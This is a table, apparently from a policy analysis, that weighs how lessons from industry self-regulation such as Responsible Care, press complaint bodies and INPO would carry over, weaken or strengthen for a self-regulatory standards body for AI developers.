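| A body that needs its members' consent struggles to tighten its rules | Carries over | The Standards Authority would also depend on contracts that its members choose to sign |
| Membership is a poor guide to conduct | Carries over | Responsible Care's members were dirtier than similar companies outside it |
| Complaints miss secret faults | Carries over | The public can't see inside a training run any more than inside a newsroom |
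| Legal regulation threatens free expression | Weaker | Many safety rules, such as those against theft of model weights, don't restrict speech |
| Members lose little business by leaving | Weaker | Corporate customers and insurers could insist on a certified audit |
| Publicity is enough to deter many faults | Weaker | A company can gain far more from releasing a model early than a newspaper gains from a headline |
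| Members resist rulings that cost them a lot | Stronger | Delaying a model costs far more than printing a correction |
| Companies outside the body make restraint harder for its members | Stronger | They include foreign developers and companies that give their models away |
| A ruling after the event comes too late for the worst harms | Stronger | Some AI harms could be very large and impossible to reverse |
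| Self-regulation works better with a public authority behind it | Stronger | INPO relied on the NRC, and competition law may stop private companies from enforcing a joint delay |
| An industry's leaders can shape the rules to suit themselves | Stronger | A few companies would write standards that their smaller rivals might have to meet |
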